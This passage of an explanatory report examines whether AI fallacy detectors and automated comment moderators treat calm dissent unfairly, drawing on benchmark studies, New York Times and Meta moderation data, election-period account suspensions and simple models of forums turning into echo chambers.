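An even-handed checker that matched arguments by their form would flag all five. It would also flag comments from people who hold the majority view, since they can cite experts and popular opinion more easily than dissenters can. Which side loses more sound comments depends on how often each side uses these patterns and how strictly the software treats each one.

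If a checker flagged 60% of sound comments that follow a listed pattern and 20% of other sound comments, it would flag 40% of the sound comments from a side that used the patterns in half of them, and 28% from a side that used the patterns in a fifth.

### People disagree about what is a fallacy

Developers need reliable labels to train and test a fallacy detector, but have struggled to get them. Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In figures Helwe and colleagues collected from earlier datasets, annotators who looked only for personal attacks reached 0.79, which is good. Those who looked for eight types of fallacy in Reddit comments, one type at a time, averaged about 0.5.

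Helwe and colleagues then relabelled 200 texts from scratch, which took 130 person-hours. Their labels agreed at least partly with the original ones in only 71.5% of the texts. They also allowed a passage to have several correct answers, because they thought some disagreements were legitimate.

Helwe and colleagues then tested 13 language models and four people on finding the fallacies. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of fallacies found. GPT-3.5 was the best model at deciding whether a sentence was fallacious, scoring 0.627 compared with 0.435 for random guessing. The people averaged 0.749 on a sample of 20 texts. For naming the exact fallacy, GPT-3.5 scored 0.138 and the people 0.186. Both people and models had trouble with appeals to emotion, perhaps because writers often express emotion without using it as an argument.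 The researchers advise against using such models to flag text unless a person checks the result.

Newer models do better, but by less than one might expect. *The Facts Speak for Themselves* (Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz, 2025) found GPT weak at classifying even textbook fallacies. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) tested six language models on choosing among 13 fallacy types. Given only the types' names, the models were right 56% to 63% of the time, and the best result with extra help was 74.2%.

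One example in the dataset resembles the tram sceptic's argument. A teaching assistant suggests extra points for students who finished a hard assignment, and a professor replies that if everyone gets a perfect score for no reason, students will stop working hard. Four models put this warning in four different categories, and only one matched the dataset's answer, which was that the professor had exaggerated the proposal. On a website, the writer would have received a different explanation depending on which model was used.

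Every argument in that dataset is a fallacy, so a test on it can't measure how often a model mislabels sound arguments as fallacies, which is the error that matters most to commenters.

### Sound arguments that look like fallacies

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) measured that error directly in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*. They first asked why published false positive rates were so low. In a sample of 183 items that four datasets labelled as free of fallacies, only three were sound arguments that used the same scheme as a fallacy. The rest were mostly fragments, remarks or other kinds of argument, which a detector can leave unflagged without assessing any reasoning.

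So they made the missing test. For each fallacious comment, a language model wrote a sound argument on the same topic, at similar length and in the same casual style, that used the same scheme but answered its critical question. For example, a climate argument that cited a talk-show host would cite a climatologist instead. Singh and colleagues then ran a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa and three language models on these look-alikes:

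| Detector | Dataset's own non-fallacious comments flagged | Sound look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Three people checked 72 of the look-alikes and judged 67 of them sound. The classifier still flagged 30 of the 53 sound ones that came from CoCoLoFa comments, so bad writing by the language model doesn't explain the result.

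A second set of arguments kept the topic of the original fallacy but used a different scheme. The classifier gave 85.9% of them the fallacy label that matched the new scheme, and 0.4% the original label. It had learned to recognise which scheme an argument follows, but not whether the writer had used that scheme properly.

Singh and colleagues warn that 58.9% is not an estimate for a working website, since it depends partly on how they produced the arguments. Among real comments in the datasets, the classifier also flagged sound look-alikes more often than other genuine arguments, but there were very few look-alikes. It flagged seven of the 13 that annotators confirmed, compared with 21 of the 110 other genuine arguments.

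The language models had to answer without reasoning first, so a current model with time to think may well do better. The results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The prompt behind the table's figures listed eight fallacies and asked the model to pick one or answer "none". When the prompt asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy, all three language models flagged the look-alikes less often than the dataset's ordinary comments. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence found something similar in 2023 when they tested GPT-4 on seven sound arguments. It flagged five when it had to choose from a list of fallacies and two when it only had to say whether the argument was fallacious. Both of those two attacked someone's credibility, for example by doubting a student's complaint about copying because the student had cheated in past exams. A site that wants to teach its members the names of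 fallacies may therefore wrongly accuse more of them.

Results from a public competition are more encouraging. The sound arguments in Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) were real ones that resemble a particular fallacy without committing it, such as legitimate appeals to authority. In the official results (Touché, 2026), the best system working from the original text wrongly flagged about 17% of these arguments and missed about 22% of the fallacies. The organisers' own simple language-model baseline wrongly flagged about 77% of the sound arguments. Careful design helps, but a site that used the best system to check every comment could still wrongly send back about one in six such arguments.

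None of these tests sorted the arguments by viewpoint, and they don't show which side's patterns fare worse. In a smaller dataset, Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged 78.8% of sound appeals to authority as fallacious, a pattern that suits majorities, but only 6.8% of sound generalisations. GPT-4's two mistakes on the simpler question would have hurt contrarians instead. The eight fallacies in Singh and colleagues' main test don't include appeals to fear or personal attacks, so the most recent figures don't cover two of the patterns that matter most to pessimists and contrarians.

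### Climate and vaccine examples

Researchers often look for fallacies in misinformation, where they are easy to find. Helwe and colleagues list datasets built from articles about Covid-19 and climate change. *MisSynth* (2025) describes training models on artificial fallacies based on health misinformation. This training made one small model much better at classifying fallacies in that field. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026), which describes a competition to detect fallacies in Italian social media posts, introduces fallacies with the example of someone who dismisses vaccines because Alice caught flu after having one.

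That is bad reasoning. But if nearly every doubt about vaccines in the training data is labeled a fallacy, a model could learn to treat doubt itself as a sign of a fallacy, much as toxicity classifiers have linked the names of some groups with abuse. It might then flag someone who supports vaccination but argues, with good evidence, that one particular booster isn't worth giving to healthy teenagers.

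This is an inference from how the datasets were made. Testing it would require sound contrarian arguments on the same subjects, and none of these studies compared how a detector treats the two sides. The few relevant recorded mistakes went against the mainstream view. Singh and colleagues' classifier labelled a real comment that cited the scientific consensus on climate change as an appeal to the majority. GPT-4, choosing from a list, called a similar argument an appeal to authority. Two mistakes can't rule out a bias against climate sceptics, but they show that a pattern-matching checker can also flag arguments for the accepted view.

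### Does the software judge the argument or the conclusion?

A checker could also mark an argument down because its conclusion seems false. Bayes' rule keeps the two apart:

odds after the argument = odds before × strength of the argument

If a sceptic's argument has a strength of 4, it multiplies the odds that its conclusion is true by four. It takes a reader from 50% confidence to 80%, but a reader who started at 10% reaches only about 31% and still thinks the sceptic is probably wrong. A fair fallacy check would grade the argument's strength and ignore the reader's starting confidence.

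People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they find believable, and some language models do too. Psychologists call this belief bias and test it with syllogisms, short arguments whose logic doesn't depend on their subject. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is logically valid, though its first premise and its conclusion are false. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that 14 models were, on average, 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when the two conflicted. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, fell from 82.0% to 35.2%, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 100.0% to 99.2%.

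The best models showed almost no belief bias on syllogisms by late 2025, but a small model that a site runs to save money may still have the problem. Comments are also harder to judge than syllogisms, because a reader has to decide whether the premises are plausible, and prior beliefs can affect that decision.

Some tests of fallacy detection don't separate good judgement from belief bias. In Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's set, the sound appeal to popular opinion concludes that there is reason to believe humans are changing the climate, while the fallacious one concludes that the Earth may be flat. The sound appeal to an expert cites a virologist who explains that sneezing spreads viruses, while the fallacious one cites Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. The labels are defensible, since Hawking was a physicist, but a model could get both pairs right just by preferring the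 more familiar conclusion.

There is less evidence about politics. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the positions of nine models on 24 issues. DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite side, and changing the language of the prompt often changed a model's position. *MillStone* (2025) cites several studies that found models lean centre-left by American standards, and a critique that found serious problems with those studies' methods. In *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models shifted their stated positions when the prompt included an argument for one side.

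These studies measured models' own statements about an issue, not how they grade other people's reasoning about it. A model that leans one way might still grade both sides fairly. But in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's tests, political personas changed models' verdicts on hate speech, so a political lean could plausibly affect verdicts on fallacies too.

Models may also trust some kinds of argument too much. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used fallacious arguments to try to talk models out of correct answers. On one set of questions, GPT-4 resisted slippery slopes in 81% of cases but false appeals to authority in only 39%. A fallacy checker with the same weakness would be strict with slippery slopes, which pessimists often use, and lenient with invented experts. This is a guess based on a persuasion test of an old model, and the leniency could also help dissenters who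 invent experts.

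## What happened on sites that use AI moderators?

The New York Times opened far more articles to comments after it adopted an AI moderator in 2017, and the comments it published were about as civil as before. Twitter and Facebook reduced abuse somewhat with automatic prompts and deletions. But the researchers who studied these sites didn't sort comments by viewpoint, so their results can't show whether the software stopped more comments from one side than the other.

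### The New York Times before and after 2017

Moderators at the Times used to read every comment before it appeared, so the paper opened only some of its articles to comments. In June 2017 it launched software, built with Jigsaw and trained on the moderators' past decisions. The software estimates how likely the moderators are to reject a comment, suggests a reason (for example, that the comment is inflammatory) and plots the comment on a chart of these probabilities. The moderators then read samples from different parts of the chart and decide what to publish.

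In *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, Rajadesingan (2026) picked 12 months at random from the three years before the Times began testing the software. He compared each with the same month four years later, so that both fell at the same point in the presidential election cycle. The sample contained about 3.6 million comments and 79,824 articles, of which 19,090 were open to comments.

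The share of articles open to comments rose from 11.9% to 26.9% on contentious social issues, such as abortion and gun rights, and from 8.8% to 24.8% on everything else. These figures differ from the raw shares because they are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for factors such as an article's length and its page in the print edition. In both periods, the newspaper opened articles on contentious issues to comments more often than other articles, although Rajadesingan had expected it to avoid doing so.

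The biggest gains, though, came in sections like crosswords, real estate, cars, films and theatre. The U.S. and World sections, which carry most of the political news, had roughly average gains. Rajadesingan finds this pattern concerning because political discussion is where readers come across opposing views. He suggests that comments on social issues still take a lot of human work, even with the software.

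For a reader with an unpopular view, a closed comment section is worse than a strict filter, even though closing the section silences everyone equally. Of 100 articles on social issues where such a reader wanted to object, about 12 would have been open to comments before the change. If the moderators published 95% of the objections (an invented figure), about 11 would have appeared. After the change, about 27 articles would have been open, so about 11 objections would still have appeared even if the moderators had published only 42% of them. But the reader's opponents could also comment on the additional open articles, so the reader's share of the discussion could have shrunk even as the number of published objections grew.

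Rajadesingan then checked whether the published comments had got worse. The check used 120,000 comments on social issues, 5,000 from each month, and a set of public models that Jigsaw had trained on the Times's decisions. A comment counted as having a quality if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5. These are five of the nine measures:

| What the model looks for | Before the software | After |
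|---|---|---|
| Likely to be rejected | 27.34% | 26.92% |
| Inflammatory | 30.54% | 29.40% |
| Attacks another commenter | 19.81% | 19.99% |
| Unsubstantial | 25.99% | 27.14% |
| Toxic | 1.89% | 2.87% |

No measure changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Toxic comments became about 50% more common but were still rare. The models are also imprecise. When two people labelled 200 of the comments, the labels from the model for inflammatory comments matched theirs only 71% to 73% of the time.

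The averages hide some differences between sections. Comments in Business Day got worse on nearly every measure, while inflammatory comments became less common in World. Rajadesingan thinks the change in World is more likely to have come from closer scrutiny by the moderators than from readers sending calmer comments, since American politics was becoming more polarised. If so, people with angry opinions about foreign policy may have found it harder to get published after 2017, but the cause could have been an editorial decision rather than the software.

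People who commented in a given month did so on about 17% more articles than before. Most of that increase came from people who were already prolific, who went from commenting on 9.3 articles a month to 11.5. The share of commenters who rarely commented fell from 58.9% to 51.9%, and the share who were moderately active rose from 34.4% to 41.2%. Occasional commenters may have started commenting more often, or some may have stopped commenting, as a chilling effect would cause them to do. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

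These results all come from comparing a single newspaper before and after it adopted the software. The Times gained subscribers quickly in these years and the news changed, but Rajadesingan had no similar newspaper without the software to compare it with. Humans also stayed involved in moderation throughout. For critics of tone rules, the most serious gap is that Rajadesingan could see only the comments that the Times had published. If the moderators had begun to reject twice as many calm dissenting comments, every figure in the table could have stayed the same.

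### What full automation might have cost

One figure in the table suggests what could have happened without human moderators. Before the Times had any moderation software, its moderators read and published a set of comments, and the model later rated 27% of those on social issues as likely to be rejected. Readers would have lost about that share of them if the paper had let such a model delete everything that scored 0.5 or more. Rajadesingan used the scores only to compare quality and doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly.

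Even an accurate model can cause this kind of loss. Suppose a model gives each of 100 comments a 0.6 probability of rejection, and moderators would reject exactly 60 of them. The estimate is correct, but a rule that deletes everything above 0.5 will delete all 100, including the 40 that the moderators would have published. Moderators can use the probabilities to decide which comments to review first, but a site that automatically deletes comments above a cutoff ignores the model's uncertainty.

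The 27% figure is only a rough guide. The public model may differ from the one the Times used. Rajadesingan tested the other eight models against human labels but couldn't test this one, because the Times doesn't reveal which comments it rejects. A cautious site would also set its threshold for automatic deletion above 0.5, so it would lose fewer comments. Some of the 27% were presumably comments that a tired moderator should have rejected.

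The figure also doesn't show whose comments would have been removed. Habibi and colleagues' work on political tweets gives some reason to expect that unusual comments would be among them, but nobody has checked this at the Times.

Moderators at the Times already favoured a cheerful tone, at least when choosing which comments to praise. Several earlier studies that Rajadesingan reviews looked at "NYT Picks", the comments that moderators highlight as good examples. Picks are longer, more positive and less toxic than other comments, whereas readers give more recommendations to comments with profanity and partisan language. A model that learns from the moderators' decisions could also learn to favour cheerful comments. But the studies don't show that moderators rejected gloomy comments, which is a different decision from choosing comments to praise.

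### Ten rude comments on AOL

Full automation could also make a site more permissive. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared how software, professional moderators and ordinary users judged the same ten comments from AOL, a news portal. The research team and OpenWeb, which supplies AOL's comment software, chose two typical examples of each of five problems: violence, hate speech, sexual explicitness, personal attacks, and doxxing (revealing someone's private details).

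OpenWeb's system combines several signals, including Perspective's. It either publishes a comment at once and has a professional check it afterwards, or holds it until a professional approves it. For the ten comments, Barnoy had both the software's first decision and the professional's final one. OpenWeb then asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up and received 8,588 answers.

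The software published seven of the ten comments, while the professionals allowed five. The users would have left comments up in 66% of their answers. The software and the professionals agreed about six comments, including both personal attacks. In three of the other four cases, the software published a comment that a professional then blocked. In the fourth, the software held a comment in the hate speech category, and a professional approved it.

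Without its professional moderators, OpenWeb would have shown readers three more of these comments and hidden one that they did see. That looks like the opposite of the Times result, but the two samples measure different errors. Barnoy's sample contained only comments that seemed to break a rule, so it mostly shows how much abuse the software misses. The Times sample contained only comments that a human moderator had approved, so it mostly shows how often software objects to acceptable comments. A site needs both figures, and a comment as calm as the tram sceptic's would appear only in a sample like the Times's.

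Users agreed with the software in 65% of cases and with the professionals in 54%. Both rates are little better than chance, with kappas of 0.19 and 0.09. Barnoy warns against concluding that this makes the software's judgment better or more legitimate. Unlike users, professionals answer to a company that worries about its policies and risks.

When users wanted to leave a comment up, 38% said that it wasn't toxic, and 35% said that it was toxic but not bad enough to remove. Another 8% cited free speech. In one case, the software and the professionals both blocked a personal attack that 56% of users would have published. A forum that set its threshold by asking its members might therefore let through more heated comments than one that relied on professionals, which would benefit an angry tram sceptic but not the people targeted by the comments.

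When users wanted to remove a comment, they usually named one of the five problems. But in 6.4% of removals, they complained that the comment was untrue, misleading or conspiratorial, although Barnoy had chosen these ten comments for their incivility. That share is small, and some of the comments may well have been false. Still, if a developer used such answers to train a classifier for rudeness, a few of the examples labeled rude would reflect users' objections to what the commenter believed.

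Ten comments are too few to draw conclusions about whole categories, and the two examples of a category often got very different results. 82% of users would have kept one violent comment up, while 51% would have kept the other. OpenWeb designed and ran the survey itself, the respondents were unpaid volunteers, and they saw each comment without the conversation around it.

### Prompts on Twitter and deletions on Facebook

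Before Twitter became X, it tried a milder approach, asking people to reconsider drafts that its software flagged as offensive but letting them send the tweets anyway. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) describe a randomised experiment with these prompts in *Reconsidering Tweets*. People sent about 69% of the prompted tweets unchanged, revised 22% and abandoned 9%. The group that could receive prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Part of the decrease came from people writing fewer offensive tweets after they had seen a prompt.

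This was a real experiment, so the prompts almost certainly caused the change. The change was small, and users ignored the prompts more than two-thirds of the time, which should reassure anyone who fears that a polite suggestion will silence people. The 9% of tweets that users abandoned are harder to interpret, because a count of offensive tweets doesn't distinguish the slurs that Twitter hoped to stop from acceptable criticism that users were deterred from posting.

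Wikipedia's Tone Check also prompts people before they publish, asking editors of encyclopedia articles to reconsider wording that seems promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective. Editors aren't supposed to put personal opinions into articles, so a prompt that leads them to remove one has succeeded. The same edit could be a loss in a comment section, where people come to give their opinions.

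Facebook has gone further and deleted comments automatically. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied the effects with data on 412 million comments. They compared comments that scored just above the threshold for deletion with comments that scored just below it. People who write abusive comments differ from other people in many ways, but the writers just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the deletion.

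In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the conversation. People whose comments were deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards. They commented less too, but that effect wore off sooner. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had small effects that weren't statistically significant.

These results are the best evidence against the idea that automatic deletion drives people away for good. On average, the writers came back and behaved better. But a small group could easily have left without noticeably changing an average over many millions of comments, and the study didn't identify people with unpopular views. Those who came back also may not have repeated their opinions. Penney's theory would predict that a tram sceptic would return to post something agreeable, which would count as a success in the data.

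### Lawful comments that disappeared

For its 2024 report, *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined comments deleted from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. It found that between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal, depending on the country and platform. More than half were general expressions of opinion that attacked no one.

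The first of these findings is less alarming than it sounds, because the share of deleted comments that were lawful doesn't measure false positives. A site's rules usually prohibit much more than the law does. Spam, off-topic remarks, swearing and calling other members idiots are mostly lawful. If a moderator enforced a rule against insults without a single mistake, almost all the comments it deleted would still be lawful.

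The second finding is more worrying, because an opinion that attacks nobody is less likely to have broken a rule. But some of these comments could have been spam or repeats. Both the platform and the page's owner can delete comments, and people sometimes delete their own, so the figures don't separate an AI moderator's deletions from the rest.

A better measure of mistakes is the share of removals that the site's own rules didn't justify. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has started to publish its precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so fewer than 10% of removals on Facebook and fewer than 13% on Instagram were mistakes.

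Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on the two sites. People post hundreds of billions of items there each quarter, so this could still mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. As in the invented forum of a thousand comments, precision can be the same for two political sides even when the software is much more likely to remove calm posts from one of them. Meta doesn't publish the figures by viewpoint.

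### Meta hands more decisions to language models

Meta is the largest current case of a company replacing human moderators with language models. The case covers the enforcement of all Meta's rules, including those on scams, nudity and fake accounts, so it provides very little evidence about tone. But it shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether the replacement is working.

In January 2025, Meta narrowed its automated moderation to focus on serious violations like terrorism and fraud. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation automatically had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored", according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Mistakes fell after the change, but Social Media Today argued that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. It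 also noted that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment, probably the category closest to tone, had dropped by 20%.

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its moderation work in the next few years, and that it would use fewer outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to switch only where the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems. The successes it listed involved scams, solicitation and impersonation. Sites can often settle such cases with evidence like a false web address, but they have no comparable evidence for deciding whether a sarcastic remark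 about a politician goes too far.

By June, Meta had replaced people with language models for about half of review requests and was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Wallace (2026) summarises in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that the models learned partly from human decisions on appeals. Appeals are a sensible source because they reveal mistakes, but they cover only the decisions that users challenge, and users who have come to expect unfair treatment may not appeal.

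Some Meta employees told the Financial Times that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, and that the company lacked good ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism. In November, others told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision reversed, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The company had cut some teams by half or two-thirds, according to the Guardian article quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

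These employees know the systems firsthand, though some may also have seen colleagues replaced by them or feared for their own jobs. Heer thinks Meta has no good option, because both human and AI moderation have serious problems at its size.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta replied to the Guardian that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. That improvement is modest and quite believable. If one removal in ten used to be wrong, and the 13% applies to wrongful removals, roughly one in eleven or twelve would be wrong now.

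The words "on average" matter a great deal to people with unpopular views. Here is an invented example with the same overall result:

| Kind of post | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected scams | 90 | 65 |
| Political arguments | 10 | 22 |
| All posts | 100 | 87 |

The AI in this example makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall but more than twice as many about politics. Meta's real systems may be better than people at both, but we can't tell from the published average. Software mistakes can also cluster, which seldom happens with mistakes by thousands of separate reviewers. In late 2025, before most of the change, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

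### Political accounts that went dark

Three political campaigns had trouble with Meta in October 2026. The No Kings coalition, which organises protests against the Trump administration, lost its Instagram account for about 90 minutes on October 17, at the height of a national day of action. Meta apologised and first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. A day later, it said instead that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate, and that a security system had mistaken this for an automated attack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). The organisers said that the explanation didn't make sense.

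If Meta's second explanation is right, the software reacted to how quickly something was reading, not to anything the coalition had written. But to outsiders the result looked like political censorship, and that suspicion became more reasonable when Meta changed its explanation overnight.

Ten days later, a week before the election, Instagram suspended a page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. The page went down while her team was posting from a rally and was back by the next morning. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that Meta cited "account integrity" in its notice. A campaign can't tell from that phrase what it did wrong or what to avoid next time. Meta had given Nixon until April 2027 to appeal, nearly six months after the vote.

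The Oversight Board had already criticised Meta that month. Its co-chairs said that the company's failures during elections often involve suppressing political speech or leaving up material that damages the election. They said Meta's safeguards against mistakes should have caught the No Kings suspension.

All three campaigns were on the left, including that of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. This is weak evidence of bias, because the news covers well-known campaigns that lose an account but not a village tram sceptic who does, and nobody has published how many accounts Meta wrongly restricted on each side. These views also weren't unpopular in the sense that matters here, since Lula went on to win his election with 51.8% of the vote.

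Lula's case is the most useful of the three because a court asked for a comparison of the two sides. His campaign complained on October 10 that Meta's systems favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. In one example, automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo found internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's hadn't. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

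Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally, with a possible fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It also required Meta to explain how its AI tool handled content about each candidate. The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta hadn't fully complied. It also argued that random technical faults should have affected both candidates in the same way, but these had not.

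## Can uneven flagging turn a forum into an echo chamber?

Uneven flagging can push a forum towards one opinion, though probably slowly, and nobody has followed the whole process on a site with an AI moderator. In an echo chamber, members mostly meet opinions they already hold, and dissent is rare or discounted. Critics describe a cycle that produces one. The software flags dissenters more often, so more of them leave, and others conform to avoid being flagged. The remaining members supply the reports and labelled examples used to train the software, which makes it stricter on dissent. The cycle then repeats with fewer dissenters.

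*A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2021) raises the concern that heavy moderation could make some users feel unwelcome, and that if they left, that could help turn a whole site into an echo chamber. Most of the evidence for each of these steps concerns human moderators, especially on Reddit, where volunteers run thousands of forums called subreddits.

### Ten rounds in the tram forum

Suppose the tram forum has 900 supporters and 100 sceptics, and each member posts one comment per round. The moderator hides 9.8% of the supporters' comments and 24.5% of the sceptics', the same rates as in the invented forum of a thousand comments. After each round, one in five flagged members leaves. Nobody joins or changes their mind.

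| Rounds completed | Supporters | Sceptics | Sceptics' share of members | Sceptics' share of published comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 815 | 78 | 8.7% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 738 | 61 | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 606 | 37 | 5.7% | 4.8% |

Over ten rounds, the sceptics lose about 40% of their members and the supporters lose 18%. But there are many more supporters to begin with, so about 160 supporters leave and only 40 sceptics. An owner who asked people why they were leaving would hear mostly from supporters.

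The effect on readers is modest. The chance that someone who reads 20 random comments sees no sceptical ones rises from 17% at the start to 27% after ten rounds.

The general formula is

sceptics per supporter after n rounds = (100 / 900) × [(1 − c × s) / (1 − c × m)]ⁿ

where c is the share of flagged members who leave, s is the sceptics' flag rate and m is the supporters'. With these numbers the bracket equals 0.97, so the number of sceptics per supporter falls by 3% a round and halves in about 23 rounds. If a round is a week, that takes five months. If members post once a month, it takes nearly two years.

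### Do flagged people leave?

Some people do leave, but one in five is a guess, and the real figure may be much lower. The best evidence about departures concerns human moderators on ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 23,000 comments that the subreddit's moderators had removed. People whose comments were removed left at somewhat higher rates than other members, even after the researchers allowed for earlier activity. The researchers couldn't tell whether those who left would have been useful members or a nuisance.

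Those who stayed broke fewer rules. Moderators took more than two hours to remove a comment in about 40% of cases, and some people commented again during the delay. To test whether the removals caused the change, Srinivasan and colleagues compared those comments with the same people's first comments after the removal, using people who were still waiting for a removal as a control group. They found that the removals reduced rule-breaking but not swearing.

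Software may drive away fewer people than human moderators do. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. After removals by bots, people were less likely to cut back sharply on posting, and more likely to keep posting within the rules, than after removals by human moderators. People withdrew most after removals by shared "modteam" accounts. The study was observational and identified bots by their usernames. Many Reddit bots presumably follow simple scripts and don't judge tone, and bots may also handle pettier offences, which are easier to forgive.

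Zhou and colleagues counted people as compliant if they neither withdrew nor kept breaking rules. A sceptic who came back but stopped criticising the tram would therefore count as a success, as in the study of Facebook's deletions.

There is some evidence that uneven moderation by humans can turn a forum into an echo chamber. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, matched Reddit users who had comments removed by moderators to similar users, and found that removals discouraged later political speech in the same subreddit. Membership counts would not show this effect, because people who stop talking about politics may remain members.

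### Do other dissenters go quiet?

People who think they are outnumbered often keep quiet, as the spiral of silence theory predicts, and they seem to do so more where moderators remove more posts. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked members of twelve political subreddits whether they would post opinions that they held and thought the subreddit should allow. They were likely to post about half the time when they believed most members agreed with them, but 28% of the time when they believed they were in the minority.

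People were less willing to post minority opinions than majority ones, and the gap was 0.31 points wider on a seven-point scale where the removal rate was one standard deviation higher. The researchers had expected active moderation to encourage minority opinions by making people feel safer. Members were more willing to post minority opinions where they thought the community was diverse.

The sample was small (439 answers from 58 people), and the posts were hypothetical. The link with removals is only a correlation across twelve subreddits. Strict moderators might frighten dissenters, or subreddits with more hostile members might need stricter moderators. ChangeMyView, which exists for people to disagree with each other, had the highest removal rate, at 41.5%. A forum can evidently remove many posts and still welcome dissent if its rules are designed for that.

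Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, give a theoretical reason why even a moderator that makes no mistakes could discourage calm dissenters. In their mathematical model, people post partly for the reactions they get, and readers react to both the writer's side and the tone. If readers weigh the two equally, a calm comment gets a like from half of the allies who read it and a dislike from a quarter, while a quarter of opponents like it and half dislike it. If a dislike hurts as much as a like pleases, the average reaction is worth +0.25 from an ally and −0.25 from an opponent.

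For a calm tram sceptic, the average reader is therefore worth

0.1 × 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.2

and for a calm supporter, the same sum gives +0.2. When the moderator removes toxic posts, fewer posts compete for attention, so each remaining post reaches more readers. Supporters enjoy the extra attention and post more, while sceptics find it unpleasant and post less, even though the moderator never touches their comments.

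More generally, Bao and Liu show that stricter moderation discourages calm writers when

α > (2 + ω) / [2 × λ × (1 − ω)]

Here α is the weight readers give to the writer's side, from 0 to 1, and λ is the share of readers who are opponents. A like is worth 1 to the writer, and a dislike is worth ω. When ω is −1, the threshold for α is about 0.28 for a sceptic whose readers are 90% opponents. For a supporter the threshold is 2.5, and since α cannot exceed 1, moderation always encourages supporters.

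The result depends on the assumption that the moderator removes toxic posts but leaves toxic replies alone, which isn't true of most comment sections. Removing toxic replies would make dislikes hurt less. If ω rose to −0.5, the sceptic's threshold would double to about 0.56, and in the example above, with α at 0.5, stricter moderation would make calm sceptics post slightly more. Bao and Liu derive all this from equations and don't test it on a real forum.

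### Who supplies the reports and the labels?

Supporters outnumber sceptics nine to one, so they will probably make most of the judgements a site could use to train its own classifier, as well as most of the reports. People with strong political identities don't judge both sides equally. In an experiment that Nautilus describes, participants who identified very strongly with their cause censored almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views but only about 16% of those they found more agreeable.

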